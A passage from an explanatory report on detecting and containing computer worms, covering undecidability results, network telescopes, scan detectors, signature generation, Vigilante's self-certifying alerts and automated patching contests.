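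The scanner must decide whether the original program could have a descendant with a raised flag and a full counter. Such a descendant is possible if and only if some setting of the variables makes the formula true. A scanner that always answered correctly and quickly would therefore also solve satisfiability quickly.

Spinellis calls the recognition problem "NP-complete". The proof shows that it is at least as hard as satisfiability, but an NP-complete problem must also have short evidence that can quickly confirm a "yes". This holds for this family of viruses, where the evidence is a setting that works. The proof does not establish it for every mutating virus.

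As with W, accepting some false positives removes the difficulty. A scanner can report any program that contains the virus's copying routine, whatever the values of the flag and counter. This takes time proportional to the program's length. The scanner will sometimes report a form that the virus could never produce, but this hardly matters.

False positives become a bigger problem when a virus changes so much that only a short pattern stays the same. Spinellis gives the example of an 18-gigabyte disk full of compressed music, which is likely to contain any given four-byte pattern. There are about 4.3 billion such patterns and 18 billion places on the disk where one could start, so each would appear about four times by chance.

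### Choosing which errors to accept

These theorems concern the worst case. To see how often the problem arises in other cases, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated machine. About 1.6 per cent performed a forbidden action. A test that covered only the first eight steps caught every unsafe program with four instructions, but missed 30 per cent of those with 24. A test that covered 128 steps missed none.

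The results were very different for programs written to defeat a particular checker. Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers, and each one that stopped short of running the program for the full time limit was wrong about the program written against it. Random strings of instructions are not much like real software, so little can be inferred about ordinary computers from the percentages. The second experiment is more relevant to a monitor, because a worm's author can study a detector and design around it.

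The Goldbach worm illustrates the trade-offs a monitor faces. The monitor could test the program for an hour and then let it run, at the risk of missing a worm. It could block the program for containing code that spreads, which would be a false positive if the conjecture is true. It could keep testing, perhaps for ever. Or it could accept only programs simple enough to check, and so refuse this one along with much harmless software.

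In *A Bypass of Cohen's Impossibility Result*, Bergstra and Ponse (2004) show that a tool can decide whether a program will take a hazardous step if the program's behaviour has a fixed, finite number of states. The work required is proportional to the number of states. The result does not hold for programs with unlimited memory. The tool also treats a program as safe once it calls an outside system, because the tool cannot control the reply, so a worm that fetched its next instructions over the network would pass the check at that point.

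The Linux operating system has a checker that rejects any program it cannot verify. Users can load small programs, written in a form called eBPF, into the system's core, or kernel. As *Keel* (2026) explains, a verifier first checks that each program uses memory safely and will always finish. It does not check for worms, but its caution creates extra work for developers. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examines 72 code changes that developers made because the verifier had rejected safe programs. In 27 of those changes, developers had to split a large program into smaller ones.

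One way to reduce these refusals is to have the program's side do the hard reasoning and supply a proof, which the kernel only has to check. *Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* (Sun, 2025) proposed this for eBPF, and the method verified 403 of 512 programs that the kernel had previously rejected. Starovoitov (2025), replying on the kernel developers' mailing list, asked why the collection contained about 1,500 program files when the reported figure covered only 512, so the success rate may not hold for rejected programs in general. A proof checker can also have flaws. *Keel* found 13 unknown bugs in the kernel's proof checker, some of which could let unsafe programs through.

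### Running only approved programs

A shop computer might be allowed to run only the till program, a spreadsheet and a web browser. The monitor stores a fingerprint of each, a short number computed from the whole file that practically any change to the file would alter. Before a program starts, the monitor computes its fingerprint and lets it run only if the number matches a stored one.

Suppose Cohen's program P is written to consult this monitor instead of D. P's fingerprint is not on the list, so the monitor refuses it. If P had run, it would have found that the monitor refuses it, and would have stopped without spreading. The monitor has blocked a harmless program, but there is no contradiction, because a refusal means only that P is not approved and is not a prediction of what P would do. Comparing fingerprints is quick and always finishes.

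In Pérez-Acle's terms, such a list has to include everything that users must be able to run and nothing that breaks the rules. It can leave out any amount of other safe software, which is inconvenient for the shop's owner. If the till's supplier sends a corrected version, its fingerprint won't be on the list, and the shop has to keep using the old version until somebody approves the new one. If the correction patches a flaw that a worm is using, the list delays the fix. An employee who writes a short program to sort the stock cannot run it either.

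The list is also only as reliable as the judgement of whoever approves the programs. That person faces the same undecidable question, but can reject a program when in doubt.

An approved program can still carry a worm because, as Cohen points out, data and programs are not fundamentally different. A spreadsheet file may contain instructions that the spreadsheet program carries out. In 1988, the Internet worm used an overlong request to take over the "finger" service, which any sensible list of approved programs would have included. To prevent this, the owner would have to restrict what approved programs can do with the data they receive. Cohen's example of a system restricted in this way can only display files, which may be enough for reading mail but not for developing software.

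Cohen expected cautious restrictions to push systems gradually towards complete isolation, since each mistaken refusal blocks some legitimate sharing. That assumes nobody corrects the mistakes. Staff can review refusals and add exceptions, but this takes time, and each exception could let a worm in.

### Stopping a program while it runs

A monitor can also let a program start and step in when it attempts something forbidden, so the monitor doesn't need to predict whether the Goldbach worm will ever find its number. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes a result by the computer scientist Fred Schneider, who showed that basic monitors of this kind can enforce exactly the "safety properties", which are rules that something bad never happens. The monitor must be able to prevent the action as well as see it. If it only receives a copy of the network traffic, the worm's first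 attempts get through, and the time budgets for blocking apply.

Cohen and Evans seem to disagree about how well detection by behaviour can work. Cohen argued that doing it precisely is undecidable too. He gave the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a machine can run. A compiler that compiles a new version of itself is a virus by Cohen's definition, but it does this only when given certain input, so a detector would have to analyse the input to predict when this will happen. Evans sees no theoretical reason why a behavioural monitor could not be perfect, provided that someone can define malicious behaviour precisely.

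Cohen's argument applies to a monitor that has to predict copying. A monitor that intercepts copying as it happens avoids this problem but still needs Evans's precise definition, and the rule "never send a copy of yourself to another machine" is hard to enforce. Installers and backup programs may break it for legitimate reasons. Copies may also differ, and Cohen proved that no program can always tell whether two versions of a virus are equivalent. His proof uses the same method. The two versions run the detector on themselves, then act differently if it finds them equivalent and alike if it does not.

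In practice, a monitor has to enforce a substitute rule that is easy to compute, such as a limit on how many new machines a program may contact per minute. Cohen suggested similar thresholds in 1984, accepting that they would miss some viruses and flag some harmless programs. An attacker who knows the limit can keep a worm just below it, but the worm then spreads more slowly, giving the monitor more time to react.

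## How does a monitor notice an outbreak early?

A monitor can detect an outbreak early from the traces a worm leaves on the network, even though no monitor can predict what every program will do. A worm that guesses addresses sends packets to addresses nobody uses, and most of its connections fail. As it spreads, a growing number of machines send the same content to many others. It may also infect a decoy, a machine that defenders have deliberately left open to attack. Harmless activity can produce most of these signs too, so defenders have to choose how much evidence the monitor should collect before it raises an alarm, given that the worm keeps spreading in the meantime.

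### Unused addresses and decoys

Nobody has a good reason to contact an unused address, so traffic sent there usually comes from scanning, mistakes or forged packets. A network telescope records this traffic across a large block of unused addresses. If it covers 2^20 addresses, about a million, it receives one in every 4,096 random probes. The Code-Red-like worm in the earlier simulations needs about 12,000 probes to find a vulnerable machine, so the telescope will probably receive a probe before the worm makes its first new infection.

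However, a single probe does not stand out from other stray packets. Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, scaled up a log from a real network and estimated that a telescope of this size would receive about 30 unrelated packets a minute. They put Code Red's speed at 358 probes a minute per infected machine. At that speed, the telescope would receive as many worm probes as unrelated packets only when about 340 machines were infected.

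A monitor needs much less evidence when it uses a decoy, or honeypot, which is an idle machine with unpatched flaws. *Automated Worm Fingerprinting* (Singh, Estan and colleagues, 2004) points out that any unsolicited traffic a honeypot sends out shows that somebody has broken in. The honeypot also gives analysts a copy of the worm.

A decoy gives no warning until the worm finds it. If a worm picks its victims at random from N ordinary vulnerable machines and d decoys, it infects N/(d + 1) ordinary machines on average before it reaches a decoy. With one decoy, that is half of the ordinary machines. To get a warning by the time 1 per cent are infected, defenders would need 99 decoys, all with the flaw that the worm exploits.

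### Looking for exponential growth

Zou and colleagues look for steady exponential growth in traffic, because a telescope that raised an alarm whenever traffic passed a fixed level would be set off by any burst of stray packets. Sensors report to a warning centre at regular intervals, every minute for a worm like Code Red. If traffic stays above twice its normal level for three intervals in a row, the centre starts a Kalman filter, which estimates the growth rate and revises that estimate as each noisy measurement arrives. If a worm is responsible, the estimate should settle around a constant positive value, whereas other traffic should make it wander or settle near zero.

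In one run of a Code Red simulation with 360,000 vulnerable machines, ten initial infections and sensors on 2^20 addresses, the filter started after 128 minutes. The worm reached 1 per cent of the population at 199 minutes and 2 per cent at 223, and the estimate settled at around that time.

*The Monitoring and Early Detection of Internet Worms* (Zou, Gong and colleagues, 2005) improved on this by taking the logarithm of the traffic count. Exponential growth then becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and noise matters less as the count rises. This brought detection forward to 157 minutes, when the worm had infected 0.3 per cent of the population, or about 1,100 machines. Defenders would then have 42 minutes to work out a filter, distribute it and switch it on before the worm reached 1 per cent.

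Slammer would leave defenders far less time. In the 2003 simulation, it infected 1 per cent of vulnerable machines in 45 seconds. The filter's estimate had already been steady for a while, but they would still have had only seconds to respond.

The same data can show how large the outbreak is and how large it could become. A telescope undercounts infected machines because many of them have not hit it yet. Suppose it has seen C machines so far, and each unseen machine has a probability q of hitting it in the next minute. If C′ new machines then appear, the true number infected is about

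I = C + C′/q

A telescope with 2^17 addresses has a q, the chance that it detects a given infected machine in a given minute, of about 1.1 per cent for Code Red. If it has detected 1,000 machines and detects 50 new ones in the next minute, roughly 5,600 are infected. The centre can estimate the vulnerable population by rearranging the formula for the contact rate to N = 2^32β/r, where β is the growth rate and r is the number of probes each infected machine sends a minute. A growth rate of 3 per cent a minute and 358 probes a minute give an N of 360,000, and the centre can make this estimate while nearly all of those machines are still uninfected.

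Both formulas assume that the worm picks addresses uniformly at random. The Blaster worm of 2003 instead scanned addresses in order from a starting point, so an infected machine could run for days without reaching a given block. Zou and colleagues simulated a similar worm and compared two telescopes, each with 2^20 addresses. The one with 16 large blocks recorded less than 0.1 per cent of infected machines while the worm was spreading. The one with 1,024 small blocks recorded up to 4 per cent, enough to detect the worm by the time it had infected 1.3 per cent of the population.

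These simulations provide less evidence about false positives. The researchers drew the background traffic from a normal distribution based on one network's log, which contained little variation. Real traffic can surge for many reasons. An attacker who knows the telescope's addresses could also send it a steadily growing stream of packets to imitate a worm.

### Testing one machine at a time

Few companies can set aside a million unused addresses, but any company can record which connections fail. *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) examined connection logs from two research laboratories. In those logs, leaving aside known attackers, most outside machines either succeeded every time they tried a new local address or failed every time.

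Their detector, Threshold Random Walk, decides whether an outside machine is a scanner or harmless. It considers only the machine's first attempt to reach each local address. The researchers assumed that a harmless machine succeeds with probability 0.8 and a scanner with probability 0.2, and that the attempts are independent. After each attempt, the detector updates the likelihood ratio:

L = P(outcomes so far, if a scanner) / P(outcomes so far, if harmless)

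L starts at 1. A failure is four times as likely from a scanner as from a non-scanner (0.8 against 0.2), so each failure multiplies L by 4. Each success divides L by 4.

The detector stops when L crosses one of two thresholds. If D is the required probability of detecting a scanner and F the permitted probability of a false positive, the thresholds are

upper = D/F, lower = (1 − D)/(1 − F)

With D at 99 per cent and F at 1 per cent, the detector reports a scanner when L reaches 99 and clears the machine when L falls to 1/99. While L is between those values, the detector waits for another attempt.

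The upper threshold limits false positives. A scanner is at least 99 times as likely as a harmless machine to produce any given run of outcomes that raises L to 99 or more. Adding up the probabilities of all such runs shows that a scanner is also at least 99 times as likely to trigger an alarm. Since the probability for a scanner cannot exceed 1, the probability for a harmless machine cannot exceed 1/99, or about 1.01 per cent.

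Here is a scanner that happens to find one working server:

| Attempt | Outcome | L | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Failure | 4 | Wait |
| 2 | Failure | 16 | Wait |
| 3 | Success | 4 | Wait |
| 4 | Failure | 16 | Wait |
| 5 | Failure | 64 | Wait |
| 6 | Failure | 256 | Scanner |

With these numbers, the detector only has to count each machine's failures and successes. It reports a machine as a scanner when failures outnumber successes by four, and clears it when successes outnumber failures by four. If the assumed probabilities are right, it misclassifies one in 257 scanners and one in 257 harmless machines.

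Jung and colleagues calculate that the detector should catch a scanner after 5.4 attempts on average. Their formula ignores that L overshoots the threshold by jumping from 64 to 256. Allowing for this raises the average to 6.6. In practice the detector needed about four attempts, because real scanners failed nearly every time. Detection takes longer on a crowded network, where random guesses succeed more often. If a scanner succeeds 40 per cent of the time, the formula gives an average of 11.8 attempts.

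The researchers tested the detector on a day of traffic from each laboratory. At the larger one, with about 6,000 machines, it caught all 122 scanners found by the laboratory's existing monitor, which flagged a machine only after it had tried 20 addresses. The new detector also flagged 33 of 2,811 apparently harmless machines, or 1.2 per cent. Of those 33, 29 were web crawlers or proxies (machines that pass on other people's requests). At the smaller laboratory it flagged none of the 96 harmless machines.

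The researchers acknowledge that part of this evidence is circular. They had no independent record of which machines were scanners, so they labelled many machines by their share of failed connections, which the detector also measures. The 122 known scanners are better evidence, as are 13,257 machines that had tried to connect to services worms often attack. The detector caught 98.5 per cent of the 13,257, although the laboratory's firewall made most of those connections fail.

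An attacker can defeat the test by mixing probes with connections to servers known to work. If successes and failures alternate, L never reaches either threshold. Connections from harmless machines also fail more often on some networks than on others. In *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011) point to networks where machines and services come and go, so an address that worked yesterday may no longer work today.

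### Stopping a scanner within ten attempts

A detector at a company's border may see only one or two probes from each infected machine outside, but it sees far more of the probes from an infected machine inside. *Very Fast Containment of Scanning Worms* (Weaver, Staniford and Paxson, 2004) therefore proposes dividing a company's network into small cells, with a device at the edge of each cell to detect and block scanning from inside that cell.

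The device has to keep up with a fast network while using little memory, so it stores a simple count for each machine. Each connection attempt adds one, and a reply subtracts two, so a successful connection lowers the count by a net one. The device also takes one failure off the count each minute. If the count goes too high, the device blocks the machine from starting new connections. Because every attempt counts as a failure until a reply arrives, the device doesn't have to wait for connections to time out, while a fast worm could send thousands more probes. *Fast Detection of Scanning Worm Infections* (Schechter, Jung and Berger, 2004) deals with fast worms by combining a sequential test with a limit on the rate of new connections.

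Weaver and colleagues report that their method can stop a scanner after fewer than ten attempts, but this depends on the settings. Successful connections give a machine credit, which a worm's failed connections can use up. With the main settings, a machine could build up a credit of 20 and was blocked when its count exceeded 10, so a worm on a busy machine with full credit could make about 30 failed connections before being blocked. In a stricter test, the researchers reduced both the maximum credit and the limit to 5 and stopped discounting old failures. Ten failures in a row would then block any machine, whatever it had done before, and five would block one that had been idle.

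They tested both settings on 72 minutes of traffic between the Internet and the larger of Jung's two laboratories. With the main settings and a limit of 10, the device would have blocked three of the roughly 6,000 machines inside, and all three were apparently harmless. The stricter settings would have flagged 13, or about 0.2 per cent. The causes included file sharing, printer monitoring and what looked like a badly configured machine.

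The researchers could not obtain traffic from inside a company, so the test gives little evidence of how often the device would block harmless machines there. Machines look for printers and shared folders more often on an internal network than on the Internet.

Even 30 attempts would be few enough to stop many worms. On the company network in the earlier table, with 1,000 vulnerable machines among 65,536 addresses, an infected machine finds an average of 0.46 victims in 30 random attempts and 0.15 in ten. Both averages are below one, so the outbreak would die out. If one address in five were vulnerable, it would find an average of two victims in ten attempts, and the worm would keep spreading.

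### The same content from many machines

Singh and colleagues built EarlyBird, a detector that looks for repeated content. It does not depend on failed connections, so it can also detect worms that spread by email. EarlyBird first counts how often each 40-byte string appears in traffic to a particular service. Most strings appear only once or twice a minute, and it ignores them. For the rest, it counts how many different machines have sent the string and how many have received it, and raises an alarm when both numbers reach 30.

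Counting every string would take too long, so EarlyBird calculates a number from each one and uses it to choose about one string in 64 to count. Copies of the same string give the same number, so EarlyBird counts either all of them or none. If a worm has 400 bytes that never change, there is a 99.6 per cent chance that EarlyBird counts at least one of its strings, compared with 92 per cent for 200 unchanging bytes.

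EarlyBird ran for eight months at the University of California, San Diego, monitoring traffic to and from about 5,000 machines. It detected every worm outbreak reported on the public security mailing lists that the researchers followed, some of them before the first public reports. It could still have missed worms that nobody reported.

Requiring a string to have at least 30 senders and 30 receivers greatly reduced false positives. In ten minutes of traffic, more than 1,000 strings had at least two of each, but only five or six had at least 30 of each, and two of those came from worms. The others were harmless recurring strings, which the researchers put on a list of exceptions. Over longer periods, they needed exceptions for more than 2,000 pieces of standard text from web and email traffic. Spam and popular BitTorrent downloads also looked like worms, since many machines send the same content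 to many others.

With the higher threshold, EarlyBird took up to five seconds to detect Slammer, compared with one second when it required only two senders and receivers. But thousands of infected machines were already sending Slammer to the university. At the start of an outbreak, a monitor with that threshold would have to wait for 30 infected machines to contact its network.

A rough calculation shows how long that might take. While a randomly scanning worm is growing exponentially, a monitor that covers A addresses has received probes from about A/(A + N) of the infected machines, where N is the number of vulnerable machines. Slammer had 75,000 vulnerable machines, so a monitor covering 65,536 addresses would have received probes from just under half of those infected. It would have received a probe from the thirtieth machine when about 64 were infected, some 51 seconds into the outbreak.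 The filtering budget for Slammer was 81 seconds.

Slammer put its entire content in every probe. Code Red had to connect to a machine before sending anything, so a monitor would see its content only when a machine answered. If 5,000 machines on the network answered, about 2,200 machines across the Internet would have to be infected before the monitor saw 30 senders. At a growth rate of 3 per cent a minute, the worm would infect 1 per cent of the population about 16 minutes later.

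A slow worm takes longer still to reach the thresholds. In May 2004, the Kibvu.B worm made only 37 attempts to infect machines on the university's network in the 40 minutes after EarlyBird first recorded it, just enough to trigger an alarm.

Encryption is a bigger obstacle, because identical copies of a worm look different on the network if each connection uses a different key. Singh and colleagues warned that widespread encryption would make their kind of analysis impossible, and most web traffic is now encrypted. A monitor can still compare content on the machines themselves or wherever an organisation decrypts its traffic.

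### Why most alarms can be false

A detector that is wrong about only 1 per cent of harmless events can still produce almost nothing but false alarms. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson describes a small office whose computers record a million log entries a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each affects ten entries, so only 20 entries in a million are evidence of an attack.

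Bayes' theorem gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = P(attack) P(alarm | attack) / P(alarm)

Suppose that the detector catches all 20 entries. The result then depends on how often it raises an alarm at a harmless one:

| False-positive rate | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 10,000 | 0.2 per cent |
| 0.1 per cent | 1,000 | 2 per cent |
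| 0.001 per cent | 10 | 67 per cent |

Missing some attacks makes much less difference. If the detector in the last row catches only 70 per cent of the entries, the share of alarms that are real falls from 67 to 58 per cent. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff cope with false alarms, but studies of people running power stations and factories suggest that most would stop trusting a detector well before half of its alarms were false.

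The same detector can therefore be very reliable in one place and nearly useless in another. At the larger laboratory, 99.8 per cent of the machines that Threshold Random Walk flagged were scanners by the researchers' labels. This was possible because about five in six of the outside machines it tested were scanners. If a company used it to test 6,000 of its own machines once a day, with the same 1.2 per cent false-positive rate, it would get about 70 false alarms a day. With one worm outbreak a year, that would be about 26,000 false alarms per outbreak.

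One remedy is to wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies as a compromise between acting on every alarm, which is expensive, and ignoring them all. For a worm, several alarms close together are much stronger evidence than one. Seventy false alarms spread randomly over a day come about 20 minutes apart on average, so five within a minute would almost never happen by chance. But false alarms can also cluster, as when a company's Internet link fails and many machines have failed connections at once. And with a fast worm, waiting even a minute may use up most of the time available to respond.

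### Sharing alarms between sites

Alarms from several sites can provide this extra evidence sooner. Weaver and colleagues simulated a company network of 131,072 addresses divided into 512 cells. Infected machines made half of their infection attempts inside the company, and each cell's device initially allowed ten attempts. If the devices did not share alarms, the worm could keep spreading when more than a fifth of addresses were vulnerable, because five internal attempts would find more than one victim on average.

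The researchers then lowered every device's limit slightly each time another device blocked a machine. In the strongest version, each block lowered the limit by 0.03 per cent, so a device would allow 7.4 attempts instead of ten after 1,000 blocks, and 2.2 after 5,000. Sharing information about blocks barely changed the density of vulnerable machines at which an outbreak could take off, because a small outbreak triggers few blocks. Above that density, sharing greatly reduced the proportion of vulnerable machines that the worm infected.

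The simulation assumed that news of a block arrived instantly. In practice, a device that notified the other cells one at a time might reach some of them after the worm did. The researchers suggest starting with the cells that the blocked machine contacted most recently, much as health officials trace the contacts of an infected person.

*A Hybrid Quarantine Defense*, by Porras, Briesemeister and colleagues, simulated a network of 1,000 machines in which each site exchanged alerts with a chosen group of others. A site started filtering only after more than one alert, and alerts counted for less as they aged. This protected sites from occasional false alarms, but a fast worm could spread before enough alerts arrived, and a slow one might never produce enough alerts close together. The researchers also tried limiting how many outside machines each computer could contact in a given time. Combining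 the two methods slowed infection substantially more than either did alone, because the limit slowed fast worms while the alerts built up.

Sharing alarms can also spread mistakes. In the system that Weaver and colleagues describe, a few false alarms make every device stricter. This causes more false alarms, and the whole network could end up blocking harmless traffic. An attacker who controlled machines in several cells could cause this deliberately. Sharing therefore helps most when sites need several independent alarms before they act and can only become so strict.

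### Worms that produce less evidence

A worm can avoid many detectors by spreading slowly. Weaver and colleagues consider a company with 256 vulnerable machines among 65,536 addresses and a worm that makes half of its infection attempts inside the company. If the detector tolerates one attempt per second, each infected machine can find a new victim about every eight and a half minutes. At one per minute, this takes about eight and a half hours, which gives people time to notice, though a slow worm can still do a lot of damage if nobody is looking for it.

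Worms can also spread along normal contacts, using an email address book or a list of machines that the victim often connects to. Most of these connections succeed, and none go to unused addresses. EarlyBird detected the MyDoom email worm because its content was repeated, but a worm that rewrote its messages could avoid that kind of detection too. *On the adaptive real-time detection of fast-propagating network worms* (Jung, Milito and Paxson, 2008) tested how quickly a machine contacts new destinations, whether or not the connections succeed. This can reveal a worm with a good list of targets, but only if it spreads quickly.

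Spread through trusted software updates is harder to see on the network. Programmers often build software from packages downloaded from a registry, a shared online collection. If a worm adds itself to a package, the next victim's machine requests the copy during ordinary work. The connection succeeds, and the copy comes from the registry's servers rather than from infected machines. Popular harmless updates reach many machines in the same way.

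The useful evidence of an outbreak is in the package registry and on the machines that install packages. A registry can compare new versions with old ones and look for the same unexpected code in packages from unrelated publishers. If it delays publication, it can do this before anyone downloads a new version. A monitor on an installing machine can watch for a newly installed package that reads stored passwords or tries to publish other packages. Singh and colleagues considered monitors on individual machines particularly useful against slow or stealthy worms, although data from only one machine cannot show that there is an outbreak.

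The base-rate problem also affects these monitors. If a registry received 20,000 new versions a day and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of them, its staff would have about 200 harmless versions to review every day. Holding back each flagged version until someone reviewed it would also delay patches, as a list of approved programs does.

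## How quickly can a monitor work out what to block or repair?

The easiest way to stop a worm once a monitor has recognised it is to write a signature for the worm's content. Describing the flaw that the worm exploits is harder, but it also stops copies that look different. Automated systems have done each of these in seconds. Writing a patch is harder still, because the patch has to remove the flaw without breaking the program, but automated systems have done it in under an hour. Installing the patch on every vulnerable machine often takes months.

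### Signatures for a worm that keeps changing

The repeated string that triggers an EarlyBird alarm can serve as a signature, but only if the worm's copies are alike. By 2005, freely available tools let attackers scramble a program differently in each copy. Newsome, Karp and Song showed in *Polygraph* that even a well-scrambled worm usually has to keep some bytes the same in every copy.

Some of these bytes belong to the protocol, and without them the request never reaches the faulty part of the program. Others make up the memory address that the worm writes over one of the program's own, so that the program jumps to the worm's code. Newsome and colleagues examined more than fifteen flaws and found that exploiting nearly all of them required some fixed content of this kind.

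One example is an attack on the Apache web server. The attacker sends a request with two "Host" lines, which the server joins in a space too small to hold them. Every version of the attack must contain "GET", "HTTP/1.1", "Host:" twice, and part of a particular memory address. The first three strings are common in harmless requests, and the address bytes sometimes turn up by chance in an upload. Very few harmless requests contain all of these in the order the attack uses.

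Polygraph starts with samples of suspicious traffic and finds the strings of two or more bytes that they share. It can then build a signature that requires all of these strings in any order, or one that requires them in a fixed order. A third type scores each string by how much more common it is in the suspicious traffic than in harmless traffic, and raises an alarm when the total is high enough.

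For the ordered type, Polygraph lines up the samples and looks for the best shared pattern. Suppose two samples are "oxnxexzxtwox" and "ytwoyoynyeyz". Both contain o, n, e and z in that order with other letters in between, and both contain "two". The first pattern has more letters, but it would match 55 per cent of random 1,000-byte messages, while "two" would match about one in 17,000. (Newsome and colleagues give a chance a hundred times smaller for "two", apparently because they wrote a fraction as a percentage.) Polygraph therefore adds one point for each matching byte and subtracts 0.8 for each gap, so the scattered letters score 4 − 3 × 0.8 = 1.6 and "two" scores 3.

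To test Polygraph, the researchers put random values in every byte that the Apache attack could vary. They then checked the signatures against ten days of web traffic from a research laboratory, about 125,000 connections. Every signature caught all copies of the attack. The best single string also matched about ten harmless connections, the unordered set of strings matched three, and the ordered set matched one. For an attack on a server that looks up Internet names, neither multi-string signature matched any of a million harmless requests.

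Three samples of a worm were enough to produce a good signature. With only two, the signature included strings that the samples shared by coincidence, so it failed to match any other copy of the worm.

Polygraph took less than ten seconds to build a signature from 100 samples on a desktop computer of the time, if all the samples came from the same worm. Suspicious traffic may contain several worms and some harmless messages, so Polygraph first has to sort the samples into groups. It tries merging every pair of groups and keeps the merger whose signature matches harmless traffic least often. It repeats this until any further merger would cause too many false positives. Sorting 25 samples and building the signatures took up to ten minutes, and the work grows with the square of the number of samples.

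Producing a signature in ten seconds would be fast enough even for a scrambled version of Slammer. By the earlier estimate, a monitor covering 65,536 addresses would receive its third sample about 23 seconds into the outbreak. It could have a signature ten seconds later, leaving 48 seconds of the 81-second filtering budget to distribute it. If the monitor had to spend ten minutes sorting mixed samples, Slammer would have infected 90 per cent of its victims by the time the signature was ready. The 2.7-hour budget for the Code-Red-like worm leaves enough time for either method. Today's computers would do the sorting much faster.

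These times do not include deciding which traffic is suspicious, and an attacker can interfere with that step. For example, a worm can carry extra fixed strings at first and drop them later, so that signatures requiring those strings stop working. Score-based signatures resisted this better because they do not need every string. But they failed completely when more than 80 per cent of the samples flagged as suspicious were harmless, while the other two types still caught the worm.

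### Describing the flaw instead of the worm

A monitor can learn more from a program under attack than from the traffic, because the program shows exactly how the attack takes control. Costa, Crowcroft and colleagues (2005) used this information in *Vigilante* to build filters that recognise an attack by what it does to the program.

The process starts with a decoy, such as a modified database server running on a machine that doesn't need one. The decoy has no normal work to do, so it doesn't matter that the modifications make it slow. It marks all data arriving from the network as untrusted and records which message and byte each piece came from. When the decoy copies untrusted data or calculates something from it, it also marks the result as untrusted.

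The decoy detects an attack when the program is about to do something dangerous with untrusted data, such as running it as code, jumping to a memory address that came from it, or passing it to a sensitive function like one that starts other programs. The decoy then stops the program and looks up where the data came from.

It then writes a "self-certifying alert", which any recipient can check without trusting the sender. The alert names the vulnerable program, includes the attacking messages and gives the position of the bytes that take control. The alert for Slammer was 457 bytes long, including the worm's 376-byte message.

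A recipient tests the alert on a copy of its own software in an isolated virtual machine. It changes the attacking message so that a successful attack makes the program jump to a harmless function that reports success. If that function runs, the software has the flaw. A false alert fails the test, so a mistaken or malicious sender cannot make the recipient block anything.

The test proves that the software is vulnerable but doesn't show whether a worm is spreading. Blocking the attack is worthwhile even if it came from a lone intruder, so Vigilante avoids much of the work of telling a worm from other unusual activity.

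To build a filter, the recipient replays the attack and records every condition the message must meet to take control. For Slammer, the first byte must be 4, and the bytes after it must be nonzero up to the position that overwrites the memory address. Every version of Slammer's attack has to meet these conditions, so the filter catches them all, however much the worm scrambles the rest of its code. The filter doesn't block harmless messages, because any message that meets the conditions can exploit the flaw.

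The researchers tested Vigilante on Slammer, Code Red and Blaster. They measured each step and also sent alerts along a chain of five machines on a local network:

| Step | Slammer | Blaster | Code Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy writes the alert | 0.018 seconds | 0.206 seconds | 2.7 seconds |
| One machine checks the alert | 0.010 seconds | 0.018 seconds | 0.075 seconds |
| Whole chain, from attack to final check | 0.079 seconds | 0.305 seconds | 3.0 seconds |
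| Recipient builds a filter | 0.024 seconds | 0.273 seconds | 3.4 seconds |

The recipient was safe as soon as it had checked the alert, because it could suspend the vulnerable program while it built the filter. Switching the filter on took less than half a millisecond and did not require a restart. With filters running and attacks arriving, the extra processor load was at most about 2 per cent.

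On the Internet, spreading the alert would take longer than analysing the attack. Costa and colleagues simulated a network of 500,000 machines, 1,000 of which passed alerts along. When one vulnerable machine in a thousand was a decoy, all three worms infected less than 5 per cent of the vulnerable population on average, even when infected machines flooded the network with fake alerts. After the worm reached a decoy, the alert took about 2.5 seconds to reach almost every vulnerable machine.

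A rough calculation gives a similar result for Slammer. With one decoy per thousand vulnerable machines, a worm choosing targets at random infects about 1,000 machines before it finds a decoy, or 1.3 per cent of the 75,000 that Slammer could infect. During the next 2.5 seconds, at the simulated growth rate, the infected share rises by about a third, to 1.8 per cent. Most of these infections happen before the worm finds a decoy, so faster analysis would help little and more decoys would help much more.

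The simulated worms spread faster than the Vigilante paper describes. The paper gives Slammer a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, but the simulated infection rate of 0.117 per second corresponds to 5.9 seconds. Vigilante became less effective when the worm was eight times as fast, when checking an alert took one second, or when the outbreak started from 10,000 infected machines. A flash worm would finish spreading before the alert arrived.

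An attacker could get past Vigilante's filter for Blaster by moving part of the message, or past its filter for Code Red by inserting certain characters. Vigilante also needs a decoy running the vulnerable program, and the attack must work again when replayed, which it may not if it depends on precise timing inside the program. Vigilante cannot detect a worm that logs in with a guessed or stolen password, as the 1988 worm sometimes did, because the program is then working as intended.

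### From a filter to a patch

A patch also stops attacks that reach the flaw in a way the filter does not cover. But the patch's author has to understand what the program was supposed to do, while Polygraph and Vigilante work without that information.

The US defence research agency DARPA has held two competitions for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. The Cyber Grand Challenge of August 2016 was, according to DARPA (2016), the first hacking tournament played entirely by machines. Mayhem, built by the Pittsburgh team ForAllSecure, won. The organisers wrote programs specially for the contest, and the machines attacked each other's copies of these programs while repairing their own (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026, *SoK*).

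The AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, used real open-source software. In the final, seven systems worked for about 143 hours without human help. Each team had $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models. The organisers had planted flaws in the software, mostly new ones modelled on old mistakes, so that the models could not have memorised the answers.

To prove that a flaw existed, a system had to supply an input that triggered it, for example by crashing the program. A patch had to fix the flaw while keeping the program working. The organisers tested each patch against the triggering inputs found by every team, which is stricter than testing it only against the input its own author found. Late answers earned fewer points.

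DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the competing AI systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), up from 37 and 25 per cent in the semifinal a year earlier. They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *AIxCC 2025*, human engineers usually need 6 to 40 hours of work per flaw.

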